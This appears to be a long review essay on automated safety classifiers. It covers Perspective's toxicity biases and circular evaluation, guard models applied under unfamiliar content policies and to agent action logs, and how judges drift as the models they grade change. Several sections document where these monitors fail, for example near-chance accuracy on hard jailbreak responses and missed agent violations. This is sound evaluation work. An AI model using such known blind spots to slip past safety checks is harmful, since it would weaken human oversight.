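Perspective seems to have worked well in this role. In 2021, when Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, Jigsaw announced that the Portuguese media company Cofina had cut its need for human moderation by 60%, and that toxic messages had fallen by 20% on the gaming platform FACEIT, which used the scores to issue warnings and bans. These are Jigsaw's own success stories, but errors are fairly easy to correct in moderation, because a moderator can read a harmless comment that gets a high score and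 approve it.

### 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues searched for research papers that used or studied Perspective and found 241. They sorted them by what Perspective did in each:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
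| Subject of a critique | 18 |

One researcher sorted the papers by hand. A language model that read the same extracts chose the same category about 80% of the time, so some papers could reasonably belong in other categories. Still, 140 of the papers used Perspective to measure or filter text, so any error it made went into their results.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the 83 baseline papers, which compared Perspective with existing labels, mostly don't validate it. If the labels are for hate speech, the comparison measures how closely toxicity scores track hate speech. If the labels are for toxicity, they usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training labels, so good agreement mainly shows that the model learned the scheme.

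### The definition, the context and the scale

The training labels don't match the published definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave. Under the crowd workers' instructions, a comment needed to meet only one of these conditions. Rieder and Skop report that a comment also counted if it was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A rude joke could therefore count as toxic even if nobody would leave because of it, and so could a polite post about a distressing subject. Researchers who cite the published definition are describing a narrower category than the one the model learned.

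It's also doubtful that toxic comments generally make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also cite evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies. Jigsaw could still be partly right, since a toxic exchange can attract other people while driving away the person it targets. But the effect then depends on the reader, and Perspective gives a single score for all readers. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

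Perspective scores each text in isolation, so it can't account for who is speaking, who the target is or what came before. This is a particular problem when people quote abuse to condemn it. In an outside test that VentureBeat reported, Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such posts correctly. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. Few comments are much longer than that, but a web page can turn abusive after the first 501 characters.

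Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, so a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability of toxicity only in that artificial mix. In a collection where only 1 text in 100 is toxic, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 4%.

### Political incivility and hate speech

Many social scientists treated toxicity and incivility as the same thing. *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021) uses the two terms interchangeably and measures both with Perspective. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues scored all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 for *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022) and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade.

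In 2025, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets found with the share of flags that were correct. If those two shares were equal at that threshold, Perspective would have found about a third of the uncivil tweets, and about two-thirds of its flags would have been wrong.

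This doesn't necessarily invalidate the finding of a 23% rise. If Perspective made errors at the same rates every year, the scores could still show the direction of the trend. But if politicians had started swearing more, the scores could have risen without a matching rise in incivility. Someone would need to compare human labels from early and late in the decade to find out which happened.

Averages can also be unreliable. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) collected human judgments of a month of broadcasts from three American news programmes. People perceived significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective couldn't reliably distinguish them because its scores were noisy for everything from civil to borderline speech. It hardly matters to a moderator looking for the worst comments whether a harmless one scores 0.05 or 0.15,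 but a comparison of mostly civil programmes depends on such small differences.

Researchers were still using Perspective in this way in 2026. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score the toxicity of posts on X from the 2024 US presidential election. They identified the political alignment of posts and users with a language model whose results they had validated against human judgments.

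Hate speech is different again, because it attacks people for belonging to a group. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well Perspective and other classifiers detect it in ordinary tweets in *HateDay*. They drew random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet. The researchers used Perspective's identity attack score, which was closest to their definition of hate speech.

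The table gives average precision, in per cent, for the seven languages that Perspective supports. This measure summarises the share of flags that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more hate speech. A random ranking would score about the same as the prevalence of hate speech, which averaged 0.7%.

| Language | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, random tweets | Best open-source hate speech model, random tweets |
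|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 | 16.0 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 | 11.6 |
| German | 53.6 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

On random tweets in a 2024 test, Perspective beat classifiers built specifically for hate speech in every language tested except German. It also beat two small language models that the researchers prompted to do the task. A tool built for another purpose can evidently be the best of those tested, though the test included no large language models.

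Performance was still poor in absolute terms, and the academic datasets greatly overstated it, especially in English. One reason is that offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones, and classifiers have trouble telling the two apart. On average, offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored highest. In Nigeria, Perspective also did much worse than an open-source model, scoring 8.6% against 30.9%.

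### Identity terms, dialect and language

Soon after the launch, people noticed that Perspective gave high scores to harmless statements about identity. Fortune (2017) reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman". In Jigsaw's own slides, published by Data Council, a simply trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82 and a plain definition of "Muslim" a score of 0.46.

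These errors came from the training data. People often attack gay people and Muslims online, so the words for these groups appear unusually often in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. To correct this, Jigsaw added thousands of harmless examples from Wikipedia articles to the original 127,820 comments. It measured the problem with a list of 51 identity terms that its staff had compiled. Rieder and Skop note that this works well for the chosen terms but does not settle how to choose them.

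Dialect causes similar errors. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that Perspective was more likely to classify tweets as toxic if they were in African-American English. They then had a language model continue each tweet 25 times, using tweets in this dialect and in "White-Aligned English", which is more typical of white Americans. Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5 for 72% of the African-American English tweets and 59% of the others.

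Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 for the two dialects. They rated only 100 continuations for each, and an average is a different measure from the worst of 25, so there could still be a modest real difference. But someone relying on the automatic scores alone would have concluded that the model was clearly more toxic after one dialect than the other.

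Perspective's largest known error is that it scores German text as more toxic than the same text in English. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher, while Italian tweets scored about the same as their translations. A website that removed everything scoring above 0.7 would remove ten times more of the tweets in German than in English. Across all thresholds, the median increase in removals was about 430%.

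A translation program might soften insults, which would make the German look worse by comparison. To check this, the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English and got similar results. German Wikipedia summaries, which are unlikely to be toxic, also scored higher than English ones.

More than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries were one of just ten values, identical to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault inside the model. Nogara and colleagues checked whether letters such as ä and ö or particular words were the cause, but found no evidence that they were. They couldn't inspect the model itself.

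This casts doubt on earlier comparisons between countries. One study found that German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones. That may be true, but Perspective would probably have scored the German messages higher even if both sets had been equally toxic. Perspective can also score non-English text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

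### Filtering training text

When a developer filters training text with a toxicity classifier, the classifier's errors can affect what a language model learns. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with C4, a large collection of English web pages. They made three versions by removing every document with a toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on each version.

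These cut-offs are far below the 0.8 that a comment section might use. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the filters removed had a score that a moderator would ignore. At such low cut-offs, a small bias in the scores can cause a filter to remove a lot of text. In another dataset from Nogara and colleagues, the median score was 0.075 for tweets from German-speaking countries and 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. A cut-off of 0.05 would have removed more than half of the tweets from German-speaking countries but less than half of the others.

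The filters reduced toxicity. With the strictest filter, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one high-scoring continuation fell from 87% to 41%, and human raters also found the model's text less toxic. But the model became worse at predicting ordinary text, performing about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

Filtering hurt predictions more for some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Predictions also worsened more for text about minority ethnic groups, especially Hispanic Americans, and for tweets in African-American English.

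Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with other methods. They made GPT-2, an already trained model, less toxic through further training, steering or discarding outputs, all based on labels from Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset. They used Perspective only to sort the test tweets. Hartmann and colleagues cite this paper on the effects of filtering with Perspective, although it did not test such filtering.

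One steering method roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, and raised it by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues blame the labels, which too often mark identity words and African-American English as toxic. If they are right, replacing Perspective with another classifier trained on the same labels wouldn't solve the problem.

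Both studies used models that are tiny by today's standards, and neither shows how much a current model would lose from such filtering.

### Perspective as teacher and examiner

RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of language models, consists of about 100,000 English prompts from the web with their Perspective scores. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the tested model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, Perspective scores them all, and the benchmark averages the results over the prompts. One measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

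Scoring each prompt by the worst of 25 continuations magnifies false alarms, just as choosing from many answers magnifies a grader's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 2% of continuations as toxic, and these errors were independent, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still fail on about 40% of prompts.

The evaluation becomes circular when Perspective has also shaped the model being tested. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop with three steps:

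1. Researchers score a collection of texts with Perspective and label everything above a cut-off, such as 0.7, as toxic.
2. They train a classifier on these labels, or use them to make a language model less toxic.
3. They evaluate the result with Perspective, or with a benchmark that Perspective labelled.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. Perspective flags 80 of them, along with 45 harmless comments, many of which mention gay people. If a benchmark treats Perspective's labels as the correct answers, a new classifier that copies Perspective will get a perfect score. A more accurate classifier that agrees with human readers about every comment will score lower, with 65 comments marked wrong: the 20 toxic ones that Perspective missed and the 45 harmless ones it flagged.

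The loop works similarly for a language model. If a filter has removed most of the training text about gay people, the model will probably write about them less often. Perspective will then produce fewer false alarms, and the model will seem safer. Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective for their filter because it was the closest match to the automatic evaluation.

They also collected human ratings, which show where the automatic score stopped being useful. Across their methods, average human ratings fell roughly in line with average Perspective scores, so the large early improvements were real. After the strongest measures, however, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Trying to lower the score further might mostly teach the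 model to avoid that word.

Filtering with a second classifier doesn't necessarily make the evaluation independent of the filter. When Welbl and colleagues filtered the model's outputs instead of its training text, they deliberately used a different classifier from the one that would grade the results. But they trained it on Civil Comments, so it may well have shared some of Perspective's errors.

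It isn't clear how much circular evaluation has distorted published results overall. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured this and that their case rests on qualitative evidence and the pattern of use across the papers. Welbl and colleagues show that the distortion can be large for a heavily filtered model, but many of the 61 evaluation papers may have tested models trained without Perspective.

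### An unusually open tool

Perspective's faults are better documented than those of most commercial classifiers, partly because Jigsaw helped people find them. It published papers, training data and descriptions of its models, and ran a public competition on reducing bias against identity terms. Free access also let outsiders test Perspective on millions of texts. Jigsaw was less open about who had labelled the data and how, so researchers could often measure a bias but not explain it.

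Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading their criticism as evidence that Perspective was worse than closed competitors, for which no comparable evidence exists. Perspective's many known faults are therefore a poor reason to switch to a grader that nobody has examined. The researchers also accept that their review may neglect cases where Perspective worked well.

### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another service. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's outputs or check a published score. Comparisons over time were already unreliable, since unannounced retraining had changed the ranking of models on one benchmark.

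Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected and saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a replacement can use this archive to see where their scores differ from Perspective's. But it can't be used to score new texts, and matching it perfectly would be a bad goal because the replacement would reproduce Perspective's errors.

The alternatives have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers only seven languages. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users supply their own written definition of what to flag. Researchers can therefore avoid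 Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, provided the guard model applies theirs instead of the one it learned in training.

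## Applying a safety classifier under a different content policy

The developers of most guard models write a content policy, have people or language models label thousands of examples under it, and train the model on the labeled examples. As OpenAI points out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier built this way is never given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

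Labels carry a lot of information about the rules behind them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a test with two annotators whose rules the researchers controlled. One treated weapons as safe and the other treated drugs as safe, and a model fitted to each annotator's labels recovered the difference. A guard model learns its labellers' rules in much the same way and will keep applying them after a customer adopts different ones.

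### One reply under three sets of categories

Suppose someone describes a mole to a chatbot and it replies, "That mole is harmless. You don't need to show it to a doctor." The correct label depends on which guard model's categories apply:

| Guard model | Categories | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| First Llama Guard, from Meta | 6: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm, planning crimes | Safe |
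| ShieldGemma, from Google | 6, including harassment, hate speech and dangerous content | Probably safe, unless bad medical advice counts as dangerous content |
| Llama Guard 3, from Meta | 13 hazards from the industry group MLCommons, including specialised advice | Unsafe |

*CourtGuard* (2026) quotes one version of the MLCommons rule on specialised advice, under which diagnosing a condition is a violation if the reply neither states any uncertainty nor suggests seeing a professional. If the chatbot had added "but I can't be sure from a description, so have a doctor look at it", the reply would be safe under all three sets. A hospital that forbids its chatbot to diagnose anything would still want to block that reply, but none of the three guard models has a category that covers it.

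A safety classifier is easier to adapt to a looser policy than to a stricter one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan et al., 2026) reports that Llama Guard users can exempt a whole category but must retrain the model to change the structure of the categories. A company that allows medical advice can therefore ignore a classifier's flags for it. But a company that wants to flag bad medical advice can't do so by lowering the threshold on the first Llama Guard, because its training labels didn't distinguish bad medical advice from good.

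### Training at one level of strictness

Piao and colleagues also measured how a change of policy affects image classifiers. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images. One image in each pair contains something potentially unsafe, such as a weapon. The other is the same image after an AI editor changed only that part, for example by turning the weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies. The loosest, L1, permits nearly all expression, and the strictest, L5, forbids even a kiss. The annotators labelled none of the images unsafe under L1 and 59% unsafe under L5.

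The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text, on labels from one level at a time. They used either supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers or reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct label. They then tested the model at all five levels, with the relevant policy in the prompt. The table shows the published results, which cover training at three of the levels. The L1 column gives accuracy in per cent because L1 has no unsafe images, which makes F1 meaningless. The other columns give F1.

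| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
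| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Fine-tuning on L1 produced a classifier that always answers "safe", whatever policy is in the prompt. Every L1 label is "safe", so a classifier can fit the training data perfectly while ignoring both the image and the policy.

Reinforcement learning on the same labels avoided the collapse but hardly changed the model. Accuracy at L1 rose only from 47.5% to 50%, even though "safe" was the only answer that received a reward. The model kept its scores at the other levels at least partly because it had learned so little, which makes those scores weak evidence for the method.

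The L4 and L5 rows are more informative because those labels are mixed. Fine-tuning on L4 made the classifier more lenient, and its score at L5 fell by 12 points. Fine-tuning on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points and lowered the L1 score by about 7 points, or roughly eight images. Scores at the levels in between changed by less than 4 points. Piao and colleagues call the drops at L1 and L2 after training on L5 severe, which seems too strong for these numbers.

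The L5 scores also make most of the classifiers look better than they are. Because 59% of the images are unsafe, a classifier that always answered "unsafe" would have an F1 of 74. Only the classifier fine-tuned on L5 scored higher.

A finished guard model did worse under a different policy. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on a benchmark that uses its own training policy but averaged 32.8 on SafeEditBench, where the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7. In one example, QwenGuard labelled a photograph of a museum gun display unsafe, citing a rule against promoting weapons, although the supplied policy expressly allowed such displays. Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their own guard model on QwenGuard's data. It averaged 45.6, well above QwenGuard but slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no guard training.

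### The same image under two policies

SafeEditBench averages can hide whether a classifier uses the policy, because a classifier may score well at L4 just by applying ordinary ideas about harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It pairs each of 265 images with about eight prompts containing different policies, so that almost every image is acceptable under some policies and not under others. Its Policy Shift Score uses pairs of prompts for which the same image has opposite correct labels, and gives credit only if the classifier gets both right. Random guessing would score about 25, and a classifier that decides from the image alone would score 0.

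The guard model that Piao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored 4.0, evidently because it gave most images the same label under both policies. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6, so these large general models used the policy much more, but still far from reliably. The guard model's F1 was 51.0, so its failure to use the policy would have been hard to detect from F1 alone.

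Song and colleagues got 72.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model by training on such pairs. Write q⁺ for an image with a policy that blocks it, q⁻ for the same image with a policy that permits it, and s for the model's score for "unsafe". The training adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\;m-[\,s(q^+)-s(q^-)\,]\big)$$

The penalty is zero only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least the margin m. The image is identical in both cases, so the model has to use the policy text. Without the penalty, average F1 dropped from 76.9 to 59.2, even with the same extra training examples.

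The model's accuracy fell from 86.3% on policies from the families it had trained on to 69.9% on new ones, even though the new ones covered the same seven risk categories. People scored 88% and 90% respectively, so the new policies weren't harder for human readers.

### A new website is an easier change

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. The paper's guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, checks web agents, which are language models that use websites. It takes a written rule and a list of the agent's steps, such as clicking a link or filling in a form, and decides whether the steps break the rule. The data covers five domains: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a map service, Reddit and the coding platform GitLab.

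The researchers trained on four of the five domains at a time, leaving out each domain in turn. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the training domains and 90.8% on the omitted domain. The lowest accuracy on an omitted domain was 90.2%.

This is good evidence that a guard model can move to a new website, but a new content policy is a bigger change. PolicyGuard-4B always receives the rule as part of its input, so in every domain "violation" means that the agent's steps break that rule. GPT-4o also wrote the rules for all five domains by the same process, after reading records of agents at work, and another language model, gpt-oss-120B, labelled most of the cases by imitating human labellers. A rule such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step" works on nearly any website, with mainly the names of the buttons changing.

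The task also requires little specialised training. Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose model, reached 89.6% on the standard test with only a prompt. When people relabelled 287 cases, they agreed with the labelling model's labels 89.8% of the time, so some of PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy may come from reproducing that model's labelling patterns, which would be the same in all five domains.

PolicyGuard-4B did worse on rules from another source. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured its F1 at 87.6 on its own benchmark and 72.0 on DynaBench, a set of conversations with user-defined rules.

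### Supplying the policy at run time

One way to handle a change of policy is to make the policy an input to the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a label. OpenAI developed this approach for an internal tool, which it trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgments about policies. It can update that tool's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

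In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every one of several policies at once, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. One mistake under any policy counts as a failure, so accuracy on a single policy can be much higher. With ten policies and independent errors, 46% overall would mean about 93% on each. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on every text. Internally, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the texts that need the slower check.

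*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested models like this on unfamiliar policies. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies, and the guard model had to name every rule the conversation broke under each one. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has a similar structure and about 33 rules, but it expresses everything in invented concepts, so a model can't rely on familiar categories of harm. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model named exactly the rules that were broken.

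| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

gpt-oss-safeguard did poorly on the second kind of policy until it judged one rule at a time. This method also gives the model the relevant context already organised, so splitting up the task doesn't account for all of the improvement. A policy with 29 rules needs 29 judgments, so a developer with a long policy should probably accept the extra computation or write a shorter policy.

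Neither method worked well with invented concepts. Exact match is a strict measure, since a model that judged each of 33 rules correctly 94% of the time would get all of them right in only 13% of conversations. But results were also much worse when counted by individual rule. When gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, its rate of disagreement with the correct sets rose from 13.6% on the second kind of policy to 32.0% on the third.

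The models may have found the policies hard to work out, rather than falling back on their learned notions of harm. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made little difference with independent rules, but with invented concepts it raised an average of strict and looser matching scores by 14.5 points. This gain is some evidence that difficulty was the problem, since extra reasoning should help less if the model is ignoring the policy. Stronger models have come out since this test in June 2026 and would probably score higher.

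### Checking whether a guard model uses the policy

*LPG* (2026) separates the two explanations better. For each unsafe example, it deletes only the rule that the example broke and keeps the rest of the policy, so the correct label becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for user-defined policies, switched in only 36%.

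A high rate on this test could come from a habit of calling everything safe. That habit can't explain DynaGuard's low rate, because the model kept flagging examples that broke none of the remaining rules. According to *DynaGuard* (2025), its safety examples came from existing collections such as WildGuard and BeaverTails, which use their own fixed definitions of harm, and this may be why it flags too much. Shuffling the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the policy's meaning stayed the same.

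The words "safe" and "unsafe" may be part of the problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) hypothesizes that safety training gives LLM judges such firm expectations about these labels that a written policy barely changes their judgments. It predicts that judges will follow a policy more closely if the labels are neutral, such as category 1 and category 2. Developers could try this with little effort.

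Adding policies to the training data helps, but perhaps only with similar policies. Pham and colleagues built UniGuard, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, without any policy-specific examples. They then trained another version with policies added and compared F1 scores on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without added policies | With added policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench (rules for web agents) | 64.78 | 70.26 |
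| DynaBench (user-defined rules) | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench (agent safety) | 66.40 | 66.54 |

PolicyGuardBench improved most, which is unsurprising because the added policies came from its own training set. DynaBench is a better test of whether the model learned to follow policies in general, and its score rose only 0.4 points. The starting score on PolicyGuardBench is also less impressive than it looks, because about 42% of the cases are violations and answering "violation" every time would give an F1 of about 60.

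The accuracy of newer guard models still varies a lot from one set of policies to another. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) was right 89.3% of the time on the AdaptiveSafety benchmark but 71.8% of the time on DynaBench. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models and found that different models did well in different policy domains. A high score on one set of custom policies is therefore not enough to show that a guard model will follow another customer's policies.

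### From prompts to responses and actions

A guard model's labels also depend on whether they describe the user's prompt or the chatbot's response. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot refuses, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe. A classifier trained only on prompts may label the refusal unsafe too, since both are about bombs. Many guard models avoid this error because they are trained on prompts and responses separately.

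Agents are harder to check because the harm may come from a sequence of ordinary steps. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent shopping for a party is allowed to buy only one cake and no alcohol, and must keep the total under $200. Adding a second cake to the basket looks harmless unless the guard model takes the first one into account. Each item may also cost less than $200 while the total is too high.

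Pham and colleagues found that guard models for prompts and responses nearly always failed on ATBench, whose cases are long records of agents using tools. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had an F1 of 85.2 on WildGuard's test prompts but 9.8 on ATBench. The much larger Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3 on ATBench, and PolicyGuard-4B scored 7.1, even though it was trained on agents' actions. Its training cases all included an explicit rule to check, and training on agents' actions evidently wasn't enough when no rule was given.

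UniGuard trains Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B on the same cases written in different formats. A language model rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, records of one agent, and records of several agents working together. Training pulls the model's internal representations of the versions of a case closer together if those versions have the same label. F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while performance on ordinary prompts and responses fell by about a third of a point on average. Without the training term that pulls the representations together, F1 on ATBench was 42.6.

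The change of format also affects how many cases a confidence threshold sends for review. Pham and colleagues set a threshold so that UniGuard would decide at least 80% of their development cases and send the rest to reviewers. On ATBench it still decided 73%. A version trained without a penalty for misplaced confidence decided only 34%, leaving about two-thirds of the cases for reviewers instead of at most a fifth.

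Labelling an agent's actions correctly often requires knowing what they did. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore run each tool call in a test environment and record the outcome before deciding whether the call broke the policy. They train their guard model on these checked examples. Compared with simply putting the policy in the agent's prompt, the system with the guard model reduced the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer legitimate requests.

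A guard model that labels steps accurately doesn't guarantee a useful agent. When Wen and colleagues used PolicyGuard-4B to block forbidden actions before they happened, the share of simulated tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. After a step is blocked, the agent still has to find a permitted one, and the guard model's accuracy on recorded steps doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds.

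## What happens when models or classifiers are updated

Suppose a guard model flags 2% of a chatbot's responses in March and 5% in April. The chatbot may have become less safe. But if the company switched to a new chatbot model in that time, the guard model may just be making more mistakes on the new model's responses. Or the guard model's supplier may have retrained it without changing its name, in which case it would now flag more of the March responses too.

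The company can check whether the guard model has changed by rescoring March's responses, since those texts are the same. If the guard model now flags 4% of them instead of 2%, it accounts for two of the three extra percentage points. The remaining point comes from the new chatbot, but the company needs human labels to tell whether it reflects more unsafe responses or more false alarms.

### Old graders and new models

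Reward models have this problem within a single training run, because the model they score keeps changing. Other graders have it whenever a developer releases a new model. But few researchers have tested one grader on successive generations of models, and the most direct test covers mathematics and general knowledge rather than safety.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. They trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems. They trained others on answers from stronger, mostly newer models, such as Gemma 3 12B, which solved 42% to 50%.

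On the mathematics problems, every judge that had learned from the weaker models was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but that can't be the whole explanation, because judges that had learned from the stronger models did worse on the weaker models' answers.

Retraining on the stronger models' answers consistently helped, and the retrained judges did as well or nearly as well on the older answers as judges trained on those. A team that can train only one judge should therefore probably use the newest answers available. The stronger group also includes much larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size.

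### Four safety judges on four models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of safety judges, compares models from different families instead of successive versions. It tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The judges graded responses from two Gemma models (1 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B to 100 HarmBench requests. Some requests were sent plainly, and others were combined with attacks meant to get past the models' safety training.

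People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers classed scores of 3 or higher as harmful. They counted 1,437 harmful responses (22%) and 5,205 harmless ones (78%), but the paper swaps the two percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm.

The researchers compared the judges' accuracy across models using 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plainly worded requests, the HarmBench classifier was right for 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Each combination of model and attack had only about 137 responses on average, so each figure is uncertain by about 8 points, and the gap between the two models is barely larger than the noise. Across all the judges, responses from the smaller models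 were slightly harder to grade.

A different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful response from Llama higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Scoring at random would give 50%.

Accuracy also varied by topic, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and by individual request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges graded most accurately raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a caption. The researchers chose these requests using the same labels they used to calculate the 70%, so accuracy on new responses to them would probably be somewhat lower.

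The audit's main limit is that people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 900 are obvious refusals that a judge labels correctly 99% of the time. If the judge is right on only half of the other 100, its overall accuracy is still 94%. A judge can therefore be near chance on the hard cases and still have the high accuracy that developers report. The audit also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, or whether the four judges would have caught them.

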